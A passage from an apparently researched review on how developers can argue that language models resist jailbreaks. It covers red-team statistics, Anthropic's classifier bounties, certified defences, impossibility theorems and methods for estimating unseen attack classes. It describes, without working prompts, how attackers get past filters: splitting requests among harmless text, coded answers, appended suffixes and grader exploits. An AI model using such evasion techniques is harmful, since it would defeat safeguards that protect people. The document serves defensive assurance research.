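*Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) probably comes closest to arguing directly from a list of attacks. Software engineers have public databases of known flaws, but Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues saw no equivalent for language models, so knowledge of attacks was scattered across papers, code and engineers' heads. They propose to collect it in an ontology, a machine-readable description of the concepts in a field and how they relate to each other.

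One part of the ontology describes attacks, defences and the model. A linked part contains the claims and evidence of an assurance case, where attacks appear as counterclaims that function as defeaters. In one example, an engineer enters the model's name, the kind of attack and its success rate from a published experiment. Software can then look up the success rate, show it in the assurance case and use it to adjust a filter. If a later experiment yields a higher rate, the engineer can update the value in one place.

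The method has no step for identifying a newly invented attack that is not in the ontology. The assurance case keeps the same claims and evidence until an engineer hears about the attack and enters it by hand.

If the attack is a variation on a familiar one, this may take only a few minutes. A new kind of attack is harder, because the ontology may lack the concepts to describe it. The paper's introduction gives the example of jailbreaks spread over several messages, which were new in 2024, and predicts that they will force engineers to redesign their defences. An entry that records the characters in a prompt and a success rate leaves out the order of the messages. The engineer would have to extend the ontology and then work out which claims in the assurance case still hold.

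The ontology is written in OWL, a standard language that by convention treats a missing statement as unknown, not false. If an engineer searches the ontology for attacks that beat the current defences and finds none, she can conclude only that nobody has recorded one there. If she concludes that no such attack exists, she is assuming without evidence that the ontology is complete.

The ontology could be quite useful for the elimination premise, since a developer with hundreds of listed attacks needs some way to track which defences still work against which attacks. But it doesn't help anyone find the attacks that are missing, and Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues don't claim that it does. They describe their work as research in progress, demonstrate it on small examples and list the need to enter everything by hand as a limitation.

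### Who can add to the list

Engineers have started asking language models to suggest doubts. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They used two assurance cases for which people had already written defeaters. The CERN argument had 103, and a smaller argument that a drone has enough charge to complete its mission had 20. They gave the model one claim at a time, with no other information about the system, and asked it for every defeater it could find.

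The model fully matched more than half of the 123 human defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17. When asked for further doubts about the drone, it suggested five that the researchers had overlooked but considered reasonable, including that the drone might have to keep dodging birds, which do attack drones. It also made some far-fetched suggestions, such as problems with the budget.

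The model did poorly on defeaters that questioned an assumption hidden in the claim. At CERN, for example, the human analysts had asked whether the equipment was monitoring the right signal, while the model's answers assumed that it was. This weakness would matter for jailbreaks, because a new class of attack may succeed by breaking an assumption that the defenders didn't know they were making. Newer models may well be better at this, but they would have to be tested on doubts that people had missed as well as on those they had already written down.

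Another early study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2024), set an easier task. GPT-4 Turbo answered 22 questions about the rules of eliminative argumentation, including requests to make up sample claims and defeaters. Two experts graded the answers from 1 (entirely correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. The model could clearly describe what a defeater looks like, but it did not have to find one in a real assurance case. Khakzad Shahandashti (2024) later gave it that task in *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* and judged it proficient.

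The most practical test is *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), from the University of Toronto and Critical Systems Labs, the consultancy behind the CERN argument. Three reviewers assessed 171 machine-generated defeaters. They rated about 52% as concrete about what was wrong, where and why, and only about 5% as beyond repair. Eight practitioners also used the paper's AI tool while developing assurance cases, and they adopted about 32% of its suggestions. In that exercise, the practitioners alone found about 23% of the defeaters and the model alone found about 30%.

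Viger argues that a language model's mistakes do little harm when it is suggesting doubts, because an invented problem only wastes some of the engineers' time, which is much better than false confidence. This seems right about any single suggestion. But the practitioners rejected about two-thirds of the model's suggestions, and people who have to read hundreds of weak doubts may start to skim. A long list can also create false confidence if a reviewer takes its length as a sign that nothing is missing.

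Somebody therefore has to separate the good suggestions from the bad, and experts disagree about which are which. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed two reviewers' ratings of the defeaters from the Toronto project. Each reviewer had scored how well a defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. Their agreement, measured by kappa, never exceeded 0.442. For the "why" scores in a cruise control case, they agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, about as many as expected by chance.

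Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier to do the scoring. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.84 against both reviewers together but between 0.43 and 0.69 against each separately. No classifier could agree closely with both reviewers, because they disagreed with each other. The classifier might still save time by discarding vague suggestions, but it assesses only how well each doubt is expressed, so it cannot detect when a list omits an important one.

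All these studies concern machines with detailed documentation, such as a collider, a drone and a car's cruise control. In an argument about jailbreaks, language models would probably be best at raising doubts about the evidence, such as whether the testers used the current version of the assistant. Such doubts come up in many assurance cases, and a model can raise them without knowing much about the system.

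Finding a new class of attack usually requires experimenting on the model to learn whether an idea works. Machines can do this too, but *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents searching for better attack methods made most of their progress by recombining known ideas and rarely found new ones. The paper describes this result as a lower bound that may reflect how the search was set up.

Attacks that combine techniques are already a problem for a list of single techniques. Half of the benchmark templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled use three or more techniques, and safeguards that stop each technique separately may not stop them together. The 34 techniques in PIAtlas form 561 pairs and 5,984 groups of three. Before releasing a model, a developer could use automated search to test many more of these combinations than a human team would. But each combination still covers an enormous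 number of possible texts, and none of the tests would include an attack that depends on a technique missing from the list.

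## What closes a doubt about a known attack class

For each attack class on its list, a developer has to close the doubt that some attack in the class might succeed. It can try many attacks from the class and report that they all failed, or it can prove that none could succeed. Almost all the evidence about deployed models comes from testing, so whether a developer can close the doubt usually depends on how much failed attacks can show.

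### Three hundred failed attacks

Suppose that testers draw n attacks at random from a class and try each one independently. If a share p of such attacks succeeds, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still believable after a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. If the library tries 300 quizzes, chosen at random from all the quizzes visitors might request, and the assistant keeps the ending secret every time, the librarian can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 quiz in 100 would reveal it.

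An attacker needs only one success and can usually try again, so a 1% miss rate that would be quite good for a spam filter can be inadequate here. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. This is about 10% for 10 attempts, 50% for 69 and 95% for 300. An attacker who tries as often as the testers did therefore has the same chance of finding a success. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 1% chance of success, the testers would need about 300,000 failures in a row.

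The developer can also limit the number of attempts. If it bans every user after ten tries, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once per account. Bans work less well against someone with many accounts.

The bound applies only to attacks sampled the way the testers sampled them, and attackers don't choose at random. FAR.AI's expert broke Grok 4.5 about twelve times as often as random search did, so even if every random attack had failed, the testers would have learned little about what an expert could do.

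Testing can't close the doubt that *some* attack in a class succeeds, because any success rate above zero makes that doubt true. It can close the narrower doubt that attacks sampled by a stated method succeed more than 1% of the time. The original work on eliminative argumentation took the same approach with its 4,603 tests, by including the failure rate in the claim. For jailbreaks, such a result can support only a claim about how much effort a successful attack takes.

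### Doubts about the test itself

Even this weaker conclusion assumes that the test results are accurate and the test was fair. A reviewer can attack either assumption with undermining or undercutting defeaters, and four of these arise for almost any red-team report.

The testers may have used a fixed set of attacks. Developers often reuse published collections, which their safeguards may have been trained on and which weren't designed to beat those safeguards. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the inventors of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The inventors may have measured correctly, but they wrongly assumed that a defence that stops old attacks will also stop people who have studied it.

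There may have been too few testers, or they may have lacked skill, time or a reason to try hard. A large number of attempts can hide this. One person who sends ten thousand prompts may be trying only three or four ideas. If so, the attempts are far from independent and the 3/n bound is much too low.

The grader may be unreliable. Testers produce too many answers for people to read, so another language model usually judges which ones are harmful. If the grader detects only a share s of the successes, the bound becomes 3/(sn). At the 24% miss rate of FAR.AI's graders, the bound for 300 failed attempts would rise from 1% to about 1.3%. That is tolerable if the misses are spread evenly across attacks. But if the grader can't decode answers in a particular code, s is zero for attacks that use it, and their successes will go undetected however many trials are run.

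Finally, the developer may have changed the model or its safeguards after the test. The new version may have lost a protection or kept an old weakness. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unmodified on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had refused every direct harmful request they tried. Rerunning every known jailbreak before each release takes little effort and would have caught this one, but it wouldn't show that the new version resists the attacks people will adapt to it.

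### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers are among the most thorough that any developer has published, and all four doubts apply to them. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to write many harmless and harmful conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on those. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first large test. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and told the participants how the system worked. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as a typical answer from a model without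 safeguards.

The participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five.

Most of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grader than by getting past the classifiers. Some participants reworded the question until it was nearly innocent, and others got very long answers that scored points for their length. These grading errors made the system look weaker than it was, so they don't undermine the result. Another report, which seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, is more worrying. Sharma and colleagues traced its success to a programming mistake that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. They attribute this to the deployment rather than the classifiers, which is fair in a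 paper about classifiers. But a safety case covers the whole system, because an attacker can exploit a flaw in any part of it.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype. The evidence for the newer version came from automated attacks, and the classifiers reduced their success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

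In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its post about the same research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports the results.

| | First exercise | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Feedback | Mostly one retry after grading | Automatic grading |
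| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |

Four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline.

The public demonstration attracted more people but probably not more hours of work, so greater effort doesn't obviously explain the different result. Other features of the demonstration would help the attackers. Participants needed to get the model to answer fewer questions, and the automatic grader told them how they were doing, which real attackers could learn only by trying to follow the model's instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have patched them.

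Chance is another possible explanation. If hours of testing were independent trials, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours would be compatible with a rate of about one every 1,600 hours. Finding one in 3,700 hours would then be unsurprising, even if the two systems were equally strong. But hours of testing aren't independent, because people learn. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, and four people did in the last two, though Anthropic had also announced cash prizes on the third day.

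*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic retested the 2025 design and then tried to improve it. The original design has one classifier for the user's message and another that sees only the model's answer. Testers got past it by scattering a harmful request among harmless material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that nobody could understand it without the question. Anthropic replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It then added a first stage that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier.

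In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions. A universal jailbreak gets it to answer all eight, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, retested | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
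| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 in the bounty programme |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final system refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and costs far less to run than the earlier ones. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust system they evaluated, which is true when robustness is measured by the rate at which testers discovered vulnerabilities.

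But the final system also had the fewest attempts. At the 2025 design's rates, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, testers would have found at most one about 12% of the time, and no universal jailbreak about a third of the time. The results are therefore consistent with either real progress or no progress.

A bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. Participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without finding one, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A reviewer who had seen only the programme's results would have closed the doubt too early. The same caution applies to the final system, which had about a third as many attempts.

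The design of the newer systems gives a better reason to think they are stronger. A classifier that sees both the prompt and the response has information that an output-only classifier lacks, so it should catch many disguises that get past the output-only one. Disguises also make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worries Cunningham and colleagues, who expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

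### Closing a class by proof

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) offers one for attacks that add text to a harmful request. Earlier researchers had used automated search to find near-gibberish strings that made models comply when added to the end of a request. Filters trained to spot gibberish soon failed because other researchers learned to generate strings that read naturally.

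Kumar and colleagues propose a defence called erase-and-check, which uses an ordinary filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The defence runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has erased d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system rejects the prompt.

The proof is short. Let P be a request that the filter flags, and let an attacker append any string of m tokens, where m is at most d. When the procedure has erased m tokens, only P is left, and the filter flags it. This holds whatever the string contains and however the attacker found it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible endings of 20 tokens, and the proof covers all of them.

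This closes a doubt in the way the elimination premise requires, but the doubt is rather narrow. The guarantee is only that added text can't get a request past the procedure if the filter would catch that request on its own. With Llama 2 as the filter, the procedure is certain to catch 92% of a standard set of harmful requests, because Llama 2 catches 92% of them when no text is added. A small classifier trained for the purpose caught all of them.

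The method also rejects some safe prompts. Suppose a visitor asks the library's assistant, "Who is the killer whale on the poster?" Erasing the last four words leaves "Who is the killer", so the system rejects the question. With up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 version accepted 97% of safe prompts and the trained classifier accepted 98%.

Covering more kinds of added text takes more computation. For a prompt of 100 tokens and at most 20 erasures, the filter has to run 21 times if the added text can only be at the end. If the attacker can insert one block anywhere, it has to run about 1,800 times. If the attacker can scatter the tokens through the prompt, it has to run more than 5 × 10²⁰ times, which is infeasible. Kumar and colleagues also describe faster versions that skip most of the checks, but these have no guarantee.

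A visitor who asks for a quiz has made a different request rather than adding to a forbidden one. Erasing parts of it cannot produce "Who is the killer?", so the certificate does not apply to him.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested whether this matters in practice in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, all written in fluent language with the harmful intent in the meaning, and tried them on six open-weight models with six defences. Erase-and-check let through the same share of attacks however many tokens it erased. A filter for statistically unusual text detected nothing in 3,000 trials. A monitor for conversations drifting towards harm missed about 88% of the successful jailbreaks. Nobody had adapted the prompts to the defences.

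None of this contradicts the proofs. Pratap and colleagues describe each certificate as conditional on the attack belonging to the assumed class, and say that outside that class the user has only whatever protection the model itself provides. A developer can therefore cite a certificate for the class it covers, but should not cite it for any other.

Some certificates also depend on an assumption that only testing can support. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote on the model's answers. Its guarantee assumes that the attack stops working once at least k characters have changed, and somebody has to measure whether it does. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this strict condition with a probabilistic one, which is more believable but gives a weaker guarantee. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify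 Smoothing* (2026) proposes another method with its own guarantee. So far, the proofs cover attacks defined by their form, such as their length or position, and nobody seems to have a comparable proof for attacks that depend on meaning.

### Why a general proof may be out of reach

Several researchers have tried to show that no such proof can cover all prompts at once. Their theorems are correct under their assumptions, but people often cite the conclusions without the assumptions.

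Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad source before anyone has entered a prompt, and training can make it tiny. The theorem assumes that α is above zero, that the bad source behaves badly after every prompt, and that the two sources remain different enough to tell apart. The number β measures how much they differ per sentence. There is then a prompt that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋, to within a margin ε, and its length in sentences is

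(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Each sentence typical of the bad source makes the model more likely to continue in the same way. Two or three sentences are enough if α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, values that fit the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimate for Llama models. If further training makes α a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs less than one extra sentence.

This result gives a reason to distrust safeguards that only make bad behaviour rarer. But it assumes that the mixture describes real models well. Wolf and colleagues support that assumption with experiments, but also list it among the limits of their framework. They ran their main experiments on one Llama 2 model and traits such as agreeableness. To find the misleading prompts, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and sampled from it, which an outsider can't readily do with a closed model.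 The theorem also doesn't cover classifiers that can block an answer. And since a better-trained model needs a longer prompt, a strict limit on prompt length could in principle stop the attack, though a limit of two sentences would make the assistant much less useful.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that classify text by its meaning. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is of a forbidden kind. A filter therefore can't correctly sort all the programs a model might read or write. Glukhov and colleagues concede that this doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and input. A filter can also be safe without sorting every program correctly if it rejects every program it can't show to be harmless, but it would then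 block a lot of harmless code.

Their other argument does apply to texts of limited length. They assume that the model can carry out any reversible transformation the user describes, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden in coded form if the reader can decode it. A visitor could agree with the library's assistant that "Tuesday" means "the colonel" and then ask who the killer is. A filter that checks only the word "Tuesday" can't distinguish an answer about the killer from one about the calendar. Since any harmless text could stand for a forbidden one in some code, a filter without access to the code has to permit everything or nothing.

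The argument is convincing for filters that read only the output. It does not cover filters that also read the conversation in which the visitor set up the code, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Glukhov and colleagues say they have no such impossibility result for filtering inputs. Real models also make mistakes when they work in code, as Claude Opus 4's lower scores suggest, though this protection will weaken as models improve.

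Glukhov and colleagues point out that an attacker can also assemble a forbidden result from several permitted answers, which no filter on single answers would detect. They recommend that developers treat the problem as one of computer security rather than give up. Security engineers control access and monitor users to manage flaws they can't remove.

The most general result concerns the difference in computing power between a model and its filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message cryptographically so that anyone can recover it, but only after a set amount of computation. The person who makes the puzzle has a shortcut for producing it quickly. Cryptographers believe that such puzzles exist but have not proved it.

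A program that writes ordinary prompts makes many random word choices. Ball and colleagues replace those choices with a puzzle that looks random and contains a forbidden request, so the resulting prompt reads like any other. They construct a model that recovers the choices from the words, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. They prove a similar result for output filters, even ones that run longer than the model, provided that judging whether an output is harmful can take far more computation still.

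The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that every model is one of them, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that the model it constructs may be contrived. In a later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) reply that an outside body which imposes a filter needs one that works for every model. They also argue that the gap in computing power is realistic, because developers use small filters to save time and money. Both points are reasonable, and they are a problem for any regulator who hopes to certify one small filter for the whole industry. A developer making a case for its own model has an easier task, because its filter only has to work for that model.

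These theorems count against the claim that no jailbreak exists, but much less against a claim about what a jailbreak costs, because none of them predicts how hard a particular system is to jailbreak. The cost of jailbreaking a developer's system could move from one end of the range in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* to the other without contradicting any of them.

The theorem about prompt filters also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal activity. The first stage of Anthropic's final 2026 system is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity while the model writes. If the model had to solve a puzzle before it could answer, the probe would read that activity after the model had solved it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the probe, but Anthropic still depends on its 198,000 attempts for evidence that the probe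 would recognise the request.

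## Estimating the attack classes not yet seen

A developer who can't show that its list of attack classes is complete might still estimate how many are missing. Ecologists have a similar problem when they trap beetles in a forest and want to know how many species they didn't catch. They can estimate this from little more than a count of how often they caught each species.

### Counting what turned up once

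In an invented example, a library has collected 200 reports of visitors getting its assistant to reveal the ending of a novel. The librarian sorts them into 14 attack classes, such as quizzes, crosswords and questions in French. Five classes contain one report each, two contain two reports each, and the other seven contain the remaining 191.

She wants to know the chance that the next report will belong to a class she has never seen. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of classes seen exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of reports, n:

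f₁/n = 5/200 = 2.5%

Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The method works by treating each of the 200 reports as if it had arrived last. A report would then have revealed a new class only if no other report belonged to its class, which is true of five reports. At this rate, the librarian should expect to wait about 40 reports for the next new class.

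The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, concerns the number of classes. It also uses f₂, the number of classes seen exactly twice:

14 + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂) = 14 + 0.995 × 25/4 ≈ 20

There are probably at least 20 attack classes, so the librarian is missing six or more. The estimate is based on the idea that if many classes have turned up once and few have turned up twice, the rare classes are only starting to appear. Her list covers about 97.5% of the reports she can expect next, but at most about 70% of the classes.

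Chao1 is a lower bound because very rare classes have almost no effect on the data. Suppose there were a thousand more tricks, each with a one in ten million chance of appearing in any given report. There would be a 98% chance that none of them appeared among the 200 reports, in which case the librarian's estimates would be unchanged.

Counts this small also make the estimates fragile. If one of the two classes seen twice had been seen a third time, the lower bound would rise from 20 to 26. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is below 1/n. For 200 reports, this guarantees only that the typical error is less than about 7 percentage points, which is a loose bound when the estimate is 2.5%. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used an automated search to find estimators with about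 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error, which makes the typical error only about a tenth smaller.

The 2.5% is also the combined probability of all the unseen tricks. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that the standard results give this total, not the probability of any one unseen event. The librarian therefore can't tell whether she is missing one fairly popular trick or hundreds of obscure ones, and the estimate doesn't measure how much damage any of them could do.

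She may also worry about classes she has seen but hardly knows. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing reasoning to cases where a machine-learning system has some data but too little to be reliable. A related formula, 2f₂/n, gives an estimate of 2% for the share of future reports that will belong to classes she has seen exactly once. Adding the unseen classes brings the estimated share of future reports for which she has at most one example of the class to 4.5%.

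### Software bugs as species

Böhme applied these methods to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input counts as a captured animal, and its species can be the path it takes through the code. Fuzzers collect far larger samples than ecologists do. One survey of tropical forest took 66 person-years to collect 129,494 insects and other arthropods, while a fuzzer can run a million inputs in a few minutes.

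Even when a fuzzer has found no bugs, engineers can estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next input will trigger one. They count an input that triggers a bug as a different species from a harmless input on the same path, so every bug the fuzzer could still find belongs to an unseen species. The chance of finding a bug is therefore no higher than the chance of finding a new species, which engineers can estimate with Good–Turing. But the estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

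Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, running a popular fuzzer on each ten times for 100 hours. For each program, the ten estimates of the chance of a new discovery were within the same order of magnitude. Estimates of the total number of paths became more accurate with time but could be badly wrong early on. In another run, on an image library, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 after nearly six hours. Then the fuzzer suddenly found many more, and the estimated total later rose to about 5,400.

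Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that the chance of finding each species stays roughly fixed, but a fuzzer changes these chances as it runs. When an input reaches a new path, the fuzzer keeps that input and makes variations of it, so nearby paths become easier to find. Böhme calls the resulting error adaptive bias. A fuzzer may also need to hit on a particular file identifier before a program does anything interesting. Böhme compares missing that identifier to surveying the world's rainforests without visiting Madagascar, home to many species found nowhere else.

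Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that the ordinary estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer learns from its results. An engineer who relies on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer than she thinks.

Researchers have since proposed estimators that allow for the fuzzer's learning, but their results disagree widely. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) compared three of these estimators on eight programs. One gave estimates that were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. The other two gave estimates that were too high, typically by a factor of 10 to 100. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that adaptive bias is smallest when the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. The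 librarian's counts, five and two, would not meet that condition.

The 2025 paper also identifies an error in the opposite direction, which matters for jailbreaks that combine techniques. In its example, the hundredth test run enters a long, unexplored part of a program and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code at once. The Good–Turing figure jumps from 0.04 to more than 10, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the *runs* that contain something seen only once, and get 3 in 100. Similarly, if one visitor's report combines five new tricks, the librarian should count it once rather than five times.

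### Jailbreak reports are a poor sample

Good–Turing assumes that each report is an independent draw from a fixed population. Jailbreak reports violate this assumption in several ways, and people copying each other may be the most damaging. Suppose the five visitors with unique tricks post them online, and one other person tries and reports each trick. The library now has 205 reports and no class reported only once. The estimated share of unseen attacks falls from 2.5% to zero, and Chao1 falls from 20 to 14. The list now looks complete, although nobody has learned anything about the missing classes.

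The librarian could remove the copies, but she would need to tell them apart from independent discoveries of the same trick. If she removes independent discoveries too, the estimate becomes too high. If a bounty programme recorded only the first report in each class, every class would appear exactly once, and the estimated unseen share would be 100%.

Attackers also look for tricks the defender has missed. The 2.5% applies to a visitor who behaves like the previous 200. A visitor who knows which tricks the library has blocked will try something else, and the chance that he uses an unlisted trick could be close to 100%. A fuzzer that learns from its results behaves similarly, but Böhme expects its adaptive bias to fade as discoveries become rarer, because it ends up varying the same inputs for hours or days. There is little reason to expect this of attackers, who get better tools and new models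 to attack.

The result also depends on how the librarian sorts the reports. Böhme mentions a study in which experts correctly judged whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee only 60% of the time. Jailbreaks, unlike bumblebees, have no natural species to sort them into. The next table shows the same 200 reports sorted in three invented ways.

| Sorting | Classes found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated unseen share | Lower bound on classes |
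|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 6 |
| Original | 14 | 5 | 2 | 2.5% | 20 |
| Fine | 60 | 40 | 10 | 20% | 140 |

A developer who wanted a low estimate could get one by merging classes. If the attacks in a merged class don't succeed or fail together, the estimate greatly understates the problem.

Finally, patches change the population of attacks. When the library blocks quizzes, people who would have asked for a quiz turn to other tricks, and the old counts describe the assistant before the patch. The librarian could start counting again after every patch, but a developer who retrains its safeguards every day would then have only one day's reports.

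### Learning from attacks that fail

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how well the best attack will work when people make many more attempts than the testers did. A language model's answers vary, so a prompt that fails in testing may succeed once in a million tries. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour, whereas the 3/n bound treats every failed prompt alike.

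They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. They expect that, for large n,

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n⁻ᵏ

where c and k are positive numbers estimated from the ten most successful prompts in the test. In an invented example, the best of 100 prompts works once in 100 million tries, and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the best of 10,000 prompts will work once in 100 tries, and the best of 100,000 will work once in ten. The developer can therefore see the danger coming before any attack has succeeded.

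To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried them on four Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how successful the best of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler statistical method were too low 72% of the time. These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but the researchers mostly measured the probability of a particular harmful answer, or of a keyword in it, rather than whether the model gave useful help.

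The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source, and the misuse experiments covered only attackers who do not adapt. A developer could use it to estimate what would happen if the library's visitors requested 100,000 quizzes instead of 1,000, but not to forecast the first request for a crossword from the quiz data. The method is therefore more useful for checking known classes of attack than for finding out whether the list of classes is complete.

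### Starting from confidence

Reliability engineers have a method for combining prior confidence in a system with a record of use without failures. It extends the survival formula for airliners, in which p is the probability that the system has no fault and q is the chance that a faulty system fails on any one use. If the system has already survived r of its n planned uses, the chance that it survives all n becomes

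[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ]

Nobody knows q, so in conservative Bayesian inference, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, engineers choose the value that makes the prediction as pessimistic as possible. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo proved that this value gives the worst case for any given p, r and n.

The result depends heavily on p. Suppose a system has survived a tenth of its planned uses. If engineers were 90% confident beforehand that it had no fault, they can be at least 93% confident that it will survive the rest. That figure drops to 60% if they were 50% confident beforehand, and to 16% if they were 10% confident. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers need a prior confidence above 90% to reach useful conclusions.

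For a language model, the fault might be a universal jailbreak that nobody has found. Given UK AISI's record of finding them, a 90% prior that a new model has none would be hard to defend. The prior would also depend on the completeness premise, so the method can extend confidence the developer already has, but it can't give a reason to think the list is complete.

### Adding up the doubts

A developer may still want to know how much an incomplete list weakens the whole case. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rule for Assurance 2.0 that they call the sum of doubts. If the conclusion follows from a set of premises, doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is no more than the sum of each premise's chance of being false.

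Suppose that a developer lists twenty attack classes and has tested each one so well that it puts the probability of a working attack in that class at only 0.01. It puts the probability that the list is incomplete at 0.3. The total doubt is

0.3 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.5

so the developer can be only 50% confident in the claim, if it wants to avoid assuming anything about how the doubts are related. If the premises are independent, it can multiply its confidence in each of them, which gives 0.7 × 0.99²⁰, or about 57%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect reasonable estimates to lie between the two results.

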